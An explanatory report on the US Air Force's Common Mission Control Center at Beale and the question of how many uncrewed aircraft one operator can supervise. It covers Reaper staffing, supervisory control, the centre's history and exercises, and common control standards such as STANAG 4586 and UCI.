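# The Common Mission Control Center and the Human Supervision of Many Uncrewed Vehicles from One Site

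## What does it mean to supervise uncrewed vehicles from a control centre?

An uncrewed system is a vehicle with no person aboard, together with the radio links and control equipment people use to direct it. The vehicle may operate in the air, on land, on the water or underwater. The US Department of Defense adopted the word "system" to include the links and equipment. As Air & Space Forces Magazine explained in *Smashing the UAV Stovepipe* (2006), most discussion of an "unmanned aerial vehicle" concerned the ground stations and satellite links as well as the aircraft.

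A control centre is a place from which people direct several uncrewed vehicles, often from thousands of kilometres away. One example is the Common Mission Control Center (CMCC), which the US Air Force built at Beale Air Force Base in California to direct uncrewed aircraft of different types. The number of vehicles a centre can run depends partly on how many each person can look after, and so on what looking after a vehicle involves. The Air Force has published little about the work of the CMCC's crews, but a good deal about the crews of two armed, propeller-driven aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator, which it retired in 2018, and the larger MQ-9 Reaper. Their practice is the natural starting point, though the CMCC may work differently.

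### One aircraft, one mission

The work starts well before take-off. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* describes the preparation for flying a remotely piloted aircraft (RPA, the Air Force's name for its larger uncrewed aircraft). An analyst briefs the crew on the type of mission, the possible targets, the armed groups in the area and the terrain. Weather staff then judge whether the aircraft can fly safely, since it may cope less well with bad weather than a fighter or an airliner.

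At an airfield near the area of operations, a launch crew flies the take-off from a ground control station, which consists of the consoles, software and radio links used to control an uncrewed vehicle. The crew uses a direct radio link, which needs a clear line of sight between antenna and aircraft. Once the aircraft is safely up, a second crew in the United States takes over and flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) calls this "remote split operations". The arrangement keeps most of the people at home and puts control of many flights in one location. *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, adds that a pilot can switch from one region to another without moving, and that the Air Force can use another launch site if weather closes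 one.

A handover is the transfer of responsibility for a vehicle from one operator or site to another. The Defense One article *Northrop completes demo of UAS common mission management software* describes two handovers during a test flight of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance aircraft. A crew at Edwards Air Force Base in California launched the aircraft and passed control to a laboratory in San Diego. Operators there flew it through a series of manoeuvres, then passed control back to Edwards for the landing.

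A Reaper's mission crew has a pilot, who flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who works the cameras and other sensors and helps to use the weapons. A mission coordinator joins them when needed. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, treated a 22-hour flight as typical, with two hours of travel each way and 18 hours over the area of interest. The job can change several times during those 18 hours. The crew may watch a road, then protect a convoy, relay radio messages and finally support troops in a fight, each time for a different commander on the ground.

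Crews relieve one another at the console while the aircraft stays in the air, which is a large part of why uncrewed aircraft appeal to air forces. Intelligence analysts elsewhere study the video and signals that the aircraft sends down. If the link fails, a Reaper can fly itself to a preprogrammed area and stay there until a crew regains control, according to Bentley (2022), *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. At the end of the mission the distant crew flies the aircraft back towards the airfield, the launch crew takes it over and lands it, and mechanics prepare it for the next flight.

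### Why "uncrewed" does not mean "unstaffed"

General William Fraser, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, told reporters that such systems were unmanned in name only (U.S. Air Force, *Unmanned aircraft take on increased importance*). The staffing figures support his point. The Air Force counts in combat air patrols, each of which keeps an aircraft in the air almost continuously for 24 hours a day, including travel to and from the target area. GAO found that one patrol requires about four aircraft, three in the region and one at a US base for training.

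Each patrol also takes about ten pilots. The Air Force settled on that number after a 2008 study of Predator squadrons, which recommended nine. Officials later told GAO that even ten was probably too few, because the study had left out launching and recovering aircraft, flight-safety evaluations and other necessary work. Squadrons rarely had ten. The number varied between 7 and 8.5 per patrol and sometimes fell to six.

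Norton counted ten sensor operators as well as the ten pilots, plus five more of each in every launch-and-recovery team. A week has 168 hours, so ten pilots sharing one seat would each spend about 17 hours a week in it, and six pilots would each spend 28. The rest of their time has to cover leave, days off, administration and professional education.

Flight crews are a small part of the staff each patrol needs. An Air Force release of June 2014, summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine, put the total at roughly 180 airmen for each Predator or Reaper patrol. The U.S. Air Force gave a figure of nearly 200 in a March 2016 caption to Clausen's article. Both numbers are rounded, and they may differ because they count different staff. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for its item *Apples and Oranges*, that a patrol by the unarmed Global Hawk took even more people, around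 260, including some 160 imagery analysts.

Demand for patrols grew faster than the supply of crews. Deptula's briefing *Air Force Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) showed Predator and Reaper patrols rising from 5 in 2004 to 38 in 2009. There were 60 by 2015, according to GAO's *Air Force Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Aircrew Staffing and Support* (2020). In September 2019, the Air Force had funded posts for 1,652 pilots of these aircraft but had only 1,320 people to fill them. The gap was wider among sensor operators, with 919 people for 1,277 posts.

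Giving each pilot more aircraft seems an obvious remedy, and Deptula calculated how many pilots it would save. At ten pilots per patrol, 50 patrols need 500 pilots, plus 70 for the seven aircraft in transit at any moment. If one pilot at one ground station instead handles two patrols and an aircraft in transit, with room for a fourth aircraft in a surge, the total drops from 570 to 250. If software then flies half of the patrols, the total drops to 150, which is 74 percent below the original 570 (the slide gives 64 percent).

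The Air Force hoped to make the first of these changes by 2012. But in 2016 Norton still found ten pilots per patrol, and in 2020 GAO still described a Reaper crew as one pilot and one sensor operator.

Another problem with the calculation is that it covers only pilots. Saving five pilots on a patrol that occupies nearly 200 people reduces the total by less than 3 percent. That saving is worthwhile because pilots are scarce and slow to train, but the patrol still needs its mechanics and analysts. Flying more aircraft also produces more video to study. When the Air Force capped its fleet at 65 patrols, its civilian head, Michael Donley, said that the sensors were already collecting data at rates that "vastly exceed what our analysts can fully exploit", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Balancing Act*.

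### Steering and supervising

Whether one pilot can control more than one aircraft depends first on the method of control. A pilot steering by hand must constantly watch the aircraft's attitude and course, move a stick, see the effect and correct it, which leaves no attention for another aircraft.

Supervisory control means giving goals to an automated system, watching it and stepping in when needed. With an uncrewed aircraft, for example, the operator marks a point on a map and sets an altitude. An autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the operator checks that the aircraft is doing what it should. The operator may have minutes to spare between instructions, and all schemes for handling several vehicles at once rely on using that time to supervise the others.

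Most systems mix the two. Norton notes that the Predator had a stick and throttle as well as an autopilot that its crew could direct by pointing and clicking. The US Army's closely related MQ-1C Gray Eagle relies on point-and-click control and takes off and lands automatically, so it needs fewer people for launch and recovery.

Deptula's briefing used cargo ports as a comparison. A conventional port employs four operators per crane, while in an automated port one operator supervises six cranes, a 24-fold gain in cranes per operator. This shows what supervisory control can do in favourable conditions. A crane repeats much the same task in a closed yard, whereas an aircraft meets weather and other traffic, and the people it supports may change its task without warning.

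Military writers often describe the same shift as a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A person in the loop must act or give approval before the system can go on, while a person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's work on remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that physically flying each aircraft "can't happen in the future". He wanted pilots to be on the loop for flying, in charge of a fleet of small aircraft that could largely operate autonomously, but to stay in the loop for airstrikes, because he expected a human to go on making those decisions.

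Deptula treated supervisory control and "man on the loop" as the same thing. They overlap, but an operator who must approve every route change is supervising an automated system while still being in the loop.

### Four terms for the operator's job

Workload is the demand that tasks make on a person's limited mental capacity. A pilot flying one Reaper in a quiet orbit has a light workload, but the same pilot may have no attention to spare when talking to troops under fire while avoiding other aircraft. Official documents also use the word more loosely to mean hours on duty. Adding pilots to the roster would shorten those hours, but it would not help a pilot whose two aircraft both need help at the same moment.

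Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A pilot who reads the fuel gauge has the first part, but also needs to realise that a headwind is using up more fuel than planned and to expect to leave the area an hour early.

The level of automation describes how a task is divided between person and machine, and how much control the person keeps. Under what engineers call management by consent, for example, software proposes a route around a storm and waits for the operator to approve it. Under management by exception, which is a higher level of automation, the software flies that route unless the operator stops it in time. The level can differ from task to task in one vehicle, so it is hard to tell from a single label such as "autonomous" what the operator has to do.

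The operator-to-vehicle ratio, written m:N, means that m operators share the supervision of N vehicles. A Reaper's pilot and sensor operator make a ratio of 2:1. This differs from the Air Force's "crew ratio" of 10:1, which is the number of pilots on the roster for each patrol, including those who are asleep, on leave or in training. The m:N ratio depends on who counts as an operator. Deptula's pilot with up to four aircraft makes a ratio of 1:4 if only the pilot counts. If two of the four aircraft are on patrol and each keeps its own sensor operator, counting those operators makes the ratio 3:4.

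### Three jobs with one name

The phrase "one operator, many vehicles" covers at least three different jobs.

One way to supervise several vehicles is to steer them in turn. The operator controls one aircraft while the others circle or follow a set course, then moves on to the next. This works as long as the vehicles can wait, but fails when two need a pilot at the same time, for instance when two groups of soldiers come under fire at once. Researchers who estimate fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle at an acceptable level of performance, often start from this model.

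Supervision can also mean overseeing several independent missions. Software flies every aircraft, and the operator watches them all and steps in when something goes wrong. The most ambitious version of Deptula's plan called for 25 pilots to monitor 25 automated patrols in this way. Those pilots would have to cover every hour of the week between them. The rest of the briefing assumes that it takes ten pilots to keep one seat filled, so 25 pilots would fill two and a half seats, and each person on duty would watch ten patrols. This was a planning target, not based on any trial. Flying may be the smaller part of the difficulty, since each mission has its own terrain, rules and people on the radio, and an operator who turns to an aircraft in trouble must first recall or work out what it was doing.

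The last is commanding a group as one unit. The operator gives a single order, such as searching a valley, and software divides the ground among the aircraft and keeps them apart. The Air Force's 2009 plan also anticipated this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roadmap for Robotics* (2009) described a single pilot controlling several aircraft as they swarm an enemy's forces. Adding a tenth aircraft to such a group may give the operator almost no extra work, because there is still only one task to follow. The work increases when the group splits between two tasks, or when one aircraft fails and somebody has to deal with it separately. A pilot with thirty aircraft in one swarm may therefore have an easier shift than a pilot with three aircraft over three different battles.

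## What is the US Air Force's Common Mission Control Center?

The name CMCC covers both the operations centre at Beale and the software its crews use. The earliest public descriptions of the CMCC are about controlling different types of uncrewed aircraft. More recent ones are about battle management, which means directing aircraft, sensors and weapons during an operation as the situation changes. The Air Force keeps most of the details secret, so the public record is mostly press releases, accounts of military ceremonies and a few trade press articles.

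### Origins

The project began in the Air Force's Rapid Capabilities Office, which develops urgent and often classified systems outside the usual purchasing channels. Its director, Randall Walden, said the office was working on the CMCC with eight contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force, Contractors Working Together On Common Mission Control Center*. They included Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Boeing, BAE Systems and Raytheon. These companies compete for most contracts, but a centre that directs several makes of aircraft needs their systems to exchange messages.

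The programme must have started between about 2013 and 2015, though the exact date is uncertain. It already existed in August 2015, and some time after its permanent building opened in 2019, Trimble described the facility as six years old in *Standards For Secretive Facility Point To Industry JADC2 Role*. Trimble also reported that a senior Air Force official saw the CMCC as an example of the role industry could play in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services.

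### What did the 2015 Global Hawk flights show?

In an August 2015 press release, Northrop Grumman (2015) announced that its Global Hawk had changed its route and its use of sensors in response to "external requests" during a series of flights. The aircraft exchanged data with the CMCC through a standard set of messages that was still emerging. Northrop Grumman did not have to change the software on board, so the new work probably happened on the ground, where a control system could turn each request into commands that the aircraft already accepted.

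The company said that the flights were "breaking the one-user to one-vehicle paradigm". It was describing an aircraft that takes requests from more than one user, although the phrase could easily be read to mean that one person had run several aircraft. Taking requests from several users does not by itself reduce the crew each aircraft needs. Reaper crews already serve several commanders in turn during one flight, and each aircraft still occupies a pilot and a sensor operator.

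A test of how many aircraft one operator can supervise would need at least two in the air at once under that operator, a realistic stream of requests and faults, and a measure of how well each mission went. Northrop Grumman did not report how many Global Hawks flew at the same time, how many people sat at the consoles, or whether one of them had to approve each change. If a pilot approved every new route, the operator-to-vehicle ratio may not have changed.

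More users can mean more work for the operator. Suppose three headquarters ask for pictures of three towns within five minutes, and the towns lie in different directions. Someone must rank the requests, check fuel and airspace, and tell two headquarters to wait. Software could do part of this, but Northrop Grumman did not describe any that did.

The flights are better evidence for the narrower point that the CMCC could work with the Global Hawk, which was designed long before it, without new onboard software. This matters because a centre cannot direct several types of aircraft if each type needs new software first.

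### The opening at Beale

By July 2018, the Air Force expected the CMCC to reach "early operational capability" in 2019 and "initial operational capability" in 2020, according to an official quoted in Inside Defense's *INSIDER Daily Digest* (2018). Initial operational capability usually means that a first unit has the equipment and training to use a system for its intended job. Inside Defense described the CMCC as an "operational prototype" for Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighter, reconnaissance and command units for war.

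The permanent building opened on 23 April 2019 (McFee, 2019, *Opening doors to the future 427th Reconnaissance Squadron ribbon cutting ceremony*). The 427th belongs to Beale's 9th Reconnaissance Wing. Katherine Burnham, a sergeant in the squadron, was pleased to have much more room than in "our other building", so the squadron had evidently worked elsewhere before. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the squadron had earlier flown the MC-12, a small crewed surveillance aircraft, and sent crews to Afghanistan.

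It is unclear whether the CMCC reached initial operational capability in 2020. Henley (2021), in *Brown takes command of Beale AFB detachment*, still called it a prototype in April 2021, as did Keel (2023), in *605th Test and Evaluation Squadron, Detachment 3 change of command ceremony*. This does not rule out initial operational capability, because an "operational prototype" may be in real use while engineers are still changing it.

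### What is the centre supposed to do?

McFee described the centre's main functions in an account of its opening, and the Air Force repeated most of them in 2024. An example makes these functions easier to follow, though its details are illustrative and do not come from the CMCC.

Suppose an aircraft's radar detects a convoy on a road, a satellite picks up radio signals from roughly the same place, and an uncrewed aircraft photographed several lorries there ten minutes ago. If the three reports are on separate screens, an analyst has to notice that they concern the same convoy. Data-fusion software compares the positions, times and directions of travel, then shows one convoy with all three pieces of evidence attached. This saves searching if the match is right, but if there were two convoys, the software may have hidden one of them.

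The CMCC gathers images, target-tracking data and other communications from aircraft, satellites, ships and ground radars, then analyses them and passes the results to other units, according to C4ISRNet's *Beale AFB picked to host new battle management squadron*.

The Air Force also wants to shorten what it calls the "task execution chain", the steps between deciding that something needs doing and getting it done. In the example, a commander wants a closer look at the convoy. An officer phones around to find a free aircraft, then reads the coordinates to its crew, who type them in and read them back. Each step takes time, and one wrong digit can send the aircraft to the wrong road.

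Messages between machines could replace much of that conversation, which is what the Air Force means by reducing "human-intensive communications". The battle manager selects the convoy on a screen, and the system sends the convoy's coordinates directly to the aircraft's ground control station. An operator there sees a proposed new route and accepts or rejects it. But a telephone call also lets a crew mention that cloud has covered the road, so the system must give them another way to report it.

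Artificial intelligence is the part of the plan that most directly affects staffing. McFee wrote that the centre "will use" AI and machine learning, with a "man-on-the-loop", to reduce "human task load". This was a statement of intent, and McFee did not say which tasks the software would take on. One operator could supervise more vehicles if software replanned their routes, but software that sorted pictures would mainly help analysts.

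Having fewer tasks does not necessarily lighten the workload either. If software takes over twenty routine messages an hour and leaves the operator with two difficult decisions, the number of tasks falls by about 90 percent, but those two decisions may have required most of the effort. The operator also has to keep checking the software.

The later announcement, U.S. Air Force's *Air Force to establish new squadron at Beale AFB*, still mentions the AI and the reduced task load but omits the phrase "man-on-the-loop". The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy because the announcement is short. In *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023), the U.S. Air Force still planned to put people "on the loop" in its wider battle network.

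### Three trials in 2020 and 2021

Most of what outsiders know about how the CMCC is used comes from exercises. Two were part of the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), an Air Force effort to connect sensors, command posts and weapons through a shared network. The Air Force called the ABMS exercises "on-ramps".

The larger one ran from 31 August to 3 September 2020. Henley (2020) reported in *605 TES Testing Effort Crucial to Ensure ABMS* that it involved 35 types of military equipment and 30 locations. The people at the CMCC acted as a battle management team in a scenario about surface-launched cruise missiles. Their job was to speed up the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Military chiefs at Andrews Air Force Base in Maryland could watch the centre's data. Testers recorded which parts of the CMCC worked and which needed improvement, but Henley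 did not report what they found.

The second on-ramp, held over two nights in March 2021, went less smoothly. The CMCC's integration laboratory and the Air Force's operations centre in Europe practised passing target information to the US Army's HIMARS rocket launchers. Connection problems limited what they could try, according to Henley (2021), in *605th TES, Det 3 & USAFE AOC demonstrate new experimental sensor-to-shooter connection*. Major Brian Hill, who commanded the test unit, saw "distinct improvements in performance" between one mission and the next. Without figures, it is impossible to tell how large the improvements were, or whether they came from better software or an extra night's practice.

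That spring Lockheed Martin ran a separate demonstration, Project Hydra, to connect the Air Force's two stealth fighters, the F-22 and the F-35, which use incompatible radio links. A U-2 spy plane carried software that translated between the links and sent data to the ground about the fighters' flight paths, their remaining weapons and possible targets found by their sensors. Operators at the CMCC and at a second centre in Nevada could see this data, as Breaking Defense's *All-Domain Demo Links U-2, F-35 & F-22* reported.

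Hydra is good evidence that the CMCC could receive data from aircraft that had previously been hard to connect. It is no evidence about supervising uncrewed vehicles, because all three aircraft had pilots on board who were responsible for flying them. Breaking Defense also did not report that anyone at Beale gave those pilots orders.

### The battle managers arrive

In February 2023 the Air Force activated a new kind of unit, the 728th Battle Management Control Squadron, at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia. Its crews help direct aircraft over the Middle East, including telling tankers where to wait to refuel them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beale AFB Getting New Battle Management Squadron as U-2s Prepare to Retire*. AFCEA's *New Air Force Squadron Builds on Middle East Operational Experience* reports that they keep watch around the clock.

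A second such squadron, the 932nd, followed at Beale on 23 January 2025. Borsos reported in *New Battle Management Control Squadron stood up at Beale AFB* that its first priority was to bring the CMCC into its work. The squadron can also test new software in the CMCC's laboratory before the Air Force adopts it elsewhere. Borsos described the 728th and the 932nd as interchangeable and together able to provide 24-hour global coverage.

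The Air Force wanted battle managers to serve several regions at once from outside all of them. The danger of basing them closer became clear in 2026, when Iran badly damaged the American air operations centre in Qatar (Gordon, 2026, *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran*).

The Air Force had planned 140 posts for the new squadron. Henley (2025) reports in *Beale C2 test detachment changes command* that its director of operations had overseen 135 people in 17 specialties by June 2025. Few of them can be at a console at any one moment. The Reaper force plans on ten people for each seat kept filled day and night. At that ratio, 135 people would fill about 13 seats, or about 27 if the 728th took half of each day. Both numbers are upper limits for this way of staffing, because some of the 135 must be managers or support staff. The 932nd may also use a different roster.

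### From flying aircraft to directing a battle

The arrival of the 932nd fits a gradual change in how people describe the CMCC. In 2015 Northrop Grumman linked its work for the programme to standard controls for "multiple UAS" (unmanned aircraft systems). Three years later Inside Defense described a battle management hub for a range of "next-generation aircraft", without saying whether they had crews. By 2021 Henley was calling the CMCC a tactical battle management prototype that would join the Theater Air Control System, the network of command posts and radar units that directs air operations in a region. The 2024 announcement explicitly mentioned managing both crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

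Trimble still used the older description of the CMCC, as a place for commanding uncrewed aircraft, after the permanent building had opened. The centre may have done both this and battle management from early on, with the Air Force becoming more willing to discuss battle management.

A Reaper pilot looks after one aircraft, including its route, fuel and radio link, while a battle manager decides which aircraft should go to which target, when each should refuel and who needs a warning. If an F-35 has engine trouble, its pilot deals with the engine while the battle manager looks for another aircraft to take over the mission. With an uncrewed aircraft, someone on the ground has to deal with the engine as well, unless its software can handle the problem.

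For the same reason, the fact that a battle manager can direct twenty fighters does not show that one person can supervise twenty uncrewed aircraft. Each fighter has at least one pilot aboard. An observer would therefore learn little about the CMCC's operator-to-vehicle ratio from the number of aircraft on a screen without also knowing who was responsible for each one.

CMCC operators could plausibly control the uncrewed aircraft directly, or send tasks to separate ground control stations where other crews fly the aircraft. Direct control could reduce the number of pilots if each operator controlled several aircraft. Sending tasks to other stations would save time and telephone calls but would not reduce the number of pilots.

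The little public evidence slightly favours the second arrangement, at least for some aircraft. In 2015, the Global Hawk responded to requests from outside, much as an aircraft with its own crew would. Henley's 2025 summary of the 932nd's work covers battle management, intelligence, targeting and integration, but not piloting. Neither fact rules out direct control, particularly since the 427th may do work that the 932nd does not.

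### Which aircraft does it control?

The Global Hawk is the only uncrewed aircraft whose manufacturer has publicly linked it to the CMCC. The last of Beale's Global Hawks left in 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The link may have continued after that, because a centre can control aircraft based elsewhere.

Reports in the aviation press have linked the 427th, and through it the CMCC, to a secret stealth reconnaissance drone known as the "RQ-180". The Air Force has not confirmed the link, and journalists invented the name, according to The War Zone's *The RQ-180 Drone Will Emerge From The Shadows*. The article draws on clues and open sources to describe an aircraft expected to fly deep inside enemy airspace, collect data from other stealthy aircraft and relay it to commanders thousands of kilometres away, who could send orders back.

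A centre like the CMCC would be an obvious place for those commanders to sit, which makes the reports plausible. But people would see this kind of match between two secret projects at the same base even if the projects were unconnected.

Another candidate is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In May 2025 the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center announced that Beale was the preferred base for a unit that would keep these aircraft ready for use, but it did not say that the CMCC would control them.

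### Test results, money and status in 2026

The Air Force has tested the CMCC but has not published an operator-to-vehicle ratio or any measurement of its operators' workload. A detachment at Beale had 35 people for testing the system in 2021. In June 2024, the outgoing head of the detachment's parent squadron listed the CMCC among the systems tested, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

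The test detachment also had problems. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Coville, who took command in 2023, later said that it had lacked "clarity of mission". It had a new name by the time Coville left in 2025. Coville's successor, Lieutenant Colonel William Singer, thought that its mission had finally become clear and that it had an energy missing for the previous six years. These remarks come from a change-of-command ceremony, where people tend to praise recent progress, so the admission of earlier confusion is more telling than the praise. That confusion concerned the test unit and does not show that the CMCC worked badly.

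DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, reported in *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)* that the Air Force had postponed an assessment of Cloud-Based Command and Control during the 2024 budget year because the software was immature. No other part of ABMS had operational testing scheduled yet. Borsos listed the CMCC and ABMS as separate parts of the Air Force's battle network, so this delay should not count against the CMCC.

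The CMCC's cost is just as hard to establish. For 2024 the Air Force asked for about $501 million for ABMS. Its description of the program's four areas of work names several projects, but not the CMCC. The CMCC's funding may come from another budget line, possibly a classified one.

Since 2022 a single office has coordinated about 50 programmes across the battle network. In August 2025 its head, Major General Luke Cropsey, called a change of approach a "course correction" after late deliveries to front-line troops, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Air Force's Big IT Programs Need 'Course Correction,' General Says*. ExecutiveGov reported that the office was due for another new leader in 2026.

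Little news of the CMCC has been published. Beale's web page about it has two items, one on the 2019 opening and the other on the test detachment's new commander in June 2025. The detachment's former parent squadron changed commanders a year later. By then, according to Henley in *Ray assumes command of 605th Test and Evaluation Squadron*, the squadron had shifted from testing systems one at a time to testing how well they work together. That shift could make separate results for the CMCC even less likely to appear.

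## How can one centre control vehicles of different makes?

An order to photograph a bridge means the same thing for any aircraft with a camera, but the commands that carry it out differ between makes. A centre that directs several makes therefore needs software to turn common orders into each vehicle's own commands, and most American uncrewed aircraft entered service without such software.

### A station for every aircraft

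Each type of uncrewed vehicle had its own ground control station, software and crews trained on that equipment. One company's station could not work with another's, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COTS and open standards drive unmanned vehicle control station architectures*.

This makes it hard to share crews. If a centre has three Reaper crews and three Global Hawk crews, and commanders need four Reapers and one Global Hawk in the air, one Reaper stays on the ground while two Global Hawk crews have nothing to fly. Six interchangeable crews could fly all five aircraft. Spare Global Hawk consoles don't help either if they cannot send commands to a Reaper.

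In December 2005, GAO reported that incompatible aircraft and sensors could delay missions in the Persian Gulf. American forces had found technical patches that let one service's systems receive another's data. But the patches slowed the data, which GAO thought could hamper attacks on targets that stay in one place only briefly.

The services had created much of this incompatibility themselves. In 2005 the Army started a separate programme for the Sky Warrior, later called the Gray Eagle, although it was a variant of the Predator from the same contractor. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) put the cost of developing it at nearly $570 million and found that the two aircraft still had little in common. The Army had ordered a new sensor although the Predator's sensor was comparable and came from the same manufacturer.

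An "open" system has separate parts that connect through published interfaces, so a customer can replace one part without going back to the original supplier. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2013) examined the Pentagon's ten largest uncrewed aircraft programmes and found that three of the Navy's four had started with an open design, but none of the Army's or Air Force's had. Officials expected one small Navy aircraft to accept at least 32 payloads from 24 manufacturers, with some taking days or months to add instead of years. Making an existing system open is harder, because engineers may have to redesign much of it.

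### The layers of a common system

A common control system separates the work that depends on the type of vehicle from the work that does not. Vehicle control is the layer that depends most on the type. It covers speed, height, fuel and engine, where an aircraft and a submarine have little in common.

Sensor control covers tasks such as pointing a camera or changing a radar's mode. Keeping it separate from flight control makes sense because two different aircraft may carry the same type of camera, and the person using the camera need not be the pilot.

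The same software can plan routes, timings and fuel reserves for several types of vehicle if it has a correct description of each type's speed, range and limits. Data fusion works only if every sensor reports times and positions in the same form. The display then shows every vehicle with the same symbols and menus.

Ernst (2016), in *Open Architecture*, set out a similar structure for the Pentagon, with more than 200 software "services". A service is a program that does one job, such as supplying the weather or reporting an aircraft's status, and exchanges data with the others through a published interface. In an early trial of the US Navy's Common Control System, software meant for many kinds of uncrewed vehicle, several suppliers provided services of this sort. Operators used the combined system to direct a simulated aircraft that tracked a moving target, as described in NAVAIR's *Navy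 completes UAS Common Control System demo*. (NAVAIR is the Naval Air Systems Command, which buys the Navy's aircraft.)

Ernst also calculated that the Navy had reused 98.9 percent of the code in the Common Control System, with programmers adding or changing fewer than 7,000 of about 606,000 lines. But a single service accounts for four fifths of the total, and several of the other counts are estimates. Lines of code are also a poor guide to effort, since engineers still have to test old code with a new vehicle.

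### What each standard fixes

The largest service in Ernst's count implements STANAG 4586, a NATO agreement on controlling uncrewed aircraft. The agreement covers the control station's connections to the aircraft and to military command networks, and specifies what the operator's display must provide. The station's core software can send every aircraft the same kind of message, which a "vehicle specific module" translates into commands that a particular type of aircraft accepts.

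The agreement, whose current edition is NATO (2017), has five levels of access to another unit's aircraft. At the first level, a unit receives the aircraft's pictures indirectly, perhaps through a headquarters. At the second, it receives them straight from the aircraft. The third level adds control of the sensors, the fourth adds flying the aircraft, and the fifth adds launching and landing it. A Reaper's mission crew has roughly the fourth level, since it leaves take-off and landing to the launch crew.

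The UCS architecture applies inside the control station. SAE International's *AIR6514 UxS Control Segment (UCS) Architecture* (2016) explains that UCS originally stood for "UAS Control Segment" and that the standard specifies the station's software services, their messages and a shared data model. The data model defines what each value means. Without it, "altitude 1,500 metres" could mean height above sea level or height above the ground. Over a plateau 1,000 metres high, the first meaning would put the aircraft 500 metres above the ground instead of 1,500.

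The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) handles messages between whole systems, such as a command centre and an aircraft's control station. Its messages are about missions, so they can give an aircraft a place to photograph and a deadline, and leave the turns to the aircraft's own software. UCI began as a standard for uncrewed aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI)*. By January 2026, when version 2.5 came out, it also covered land, sea, space and cyberspace. The U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) lets programmes choose their own hardware, operating system, data encoding and means of transmission.

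Open Mission Systems mainly standardises the connections between sensors, radios and mission software inside the aircraft, so an air force can fit a new radar without rewriting the software that connects to it. Programmes in the US Air Force, Navy and Space Force use it, according to AFRL's *OAM Brochure*.

Shared messages save the most work when there are many control stations and types of vehicle to connect. Linking five stations directly to eight types of vehicle takes 40 translators, one for each pair. If each station and each type of vehicle has one translator to a common set of messages, 13 are enough.

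In practice the saving is smaller, because compliance can be partial. NATO members may adopt STANAG 4586 "in whole or in part", and programmes that use UCI can choose only the messages they need, as Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* points out. One compliant system may therefore send a message that another compliant system cannot handle. Even systems that support the same messages may encode them differently and need a gateway between them.

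A universal interface can also reduce performance. RAND's *Universal Command and Control Language Early System Engineering Study* explored this trade-off with examples that included missile defence and electronic warfare, where a delay of a fraction of a second may matter. The same delay is usually acceptable when an operator requests a photograph.

Ernst's slides associate the CMCC with UCI, and the Navy's Common Control System with UCS. This suggests that the CMCC exchanges mission-level orders and plans, though its crews may also fly some aircraft.

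### One order, step by step

The Air Force has not published how the CMCC handles a request, so this example is illustrative. At 13:50 a headquarters asks for a photograph of a bridge by 14:30. The request includes the bridge's position, the detail needed, the deadline and the priority. It arrives as a structured message, so software can sort it at once.

The software finds three aircraft with the right camera. One is free, but it is 250 kilometres away and flies at 300 kilometres an hour, so it would arrive at 14:40. Another is only ten minutes away but would have to use its fuel reserve. The third could arrive in 20 minutes, but it is watching a road for a different headquarters.

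The software proposes the aircraft over the road, and the operator has to approve the change, an arrangement called management by consent. Sending the aircraft would leave the road unwatched for at least 40 minutes, including the flight back. The software can calculate that time, but the operator has to judge whether a possible ambush on the road might matter more than the bridge. The operator calls the headquarters that would lose the aircraft's pictures, and may also need an airspace controller's permission for the new route.

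Once the operator approves, the system sends a message with the bridge's position and the deadline. Software at the ground control station, or aboard the aircraft, converts this into waypoints, heights and camera angles. If a separate crew flies the aircraft, its pilot may also have to approve the route before the aircraft turns.

The aircraft's software then checks the route against the fuel available, the terrain and any forbidden areas. If the direct route crosses closed airspace, the software may plan a way around that adds six minutes. If no safe route meets the deadline, it refuses the task. It helps to include the reason, because an operator who sees only "rejected" has to investigate.

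The aircraft reports when it has accepted the task, when it is on its way, and when it has taken the photograph. An analyst checks that the picture shows the right bridge in enough detail. If a cloud blocked the view, the operator must decide whether to try again or send the aircraft back to the road.

Machines do most of the copying and calculating in this example. People still choose what to ask for, decide which headquarters has to wait, deal with refusals and judge the result. Planning software might take over some of these choices, but the common messages only transmit them.

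### Slow links, lost links and secret networks

A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit travels at least 72,000 kilometres to reach the aircraft, which takes about a quarter of a second. A command and its reply take about half a second, plus processing time. This delay makes steering by hand difficult but hardly affects an order that takes 20 minutes to carry out. Satellites in low orbit reduce the delay because they are much closer.

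Low bandwidth delays pictures far more than orders. Over a link of 100 kilobits a second, a two-kilobyte order takes about a sixth of a second, while a ten-megabyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes. In the bridge example, the aircraft could take its picture at 14:20 and still miss the deadline. It could send a smaller picture first, if the analyst can work with less detail.

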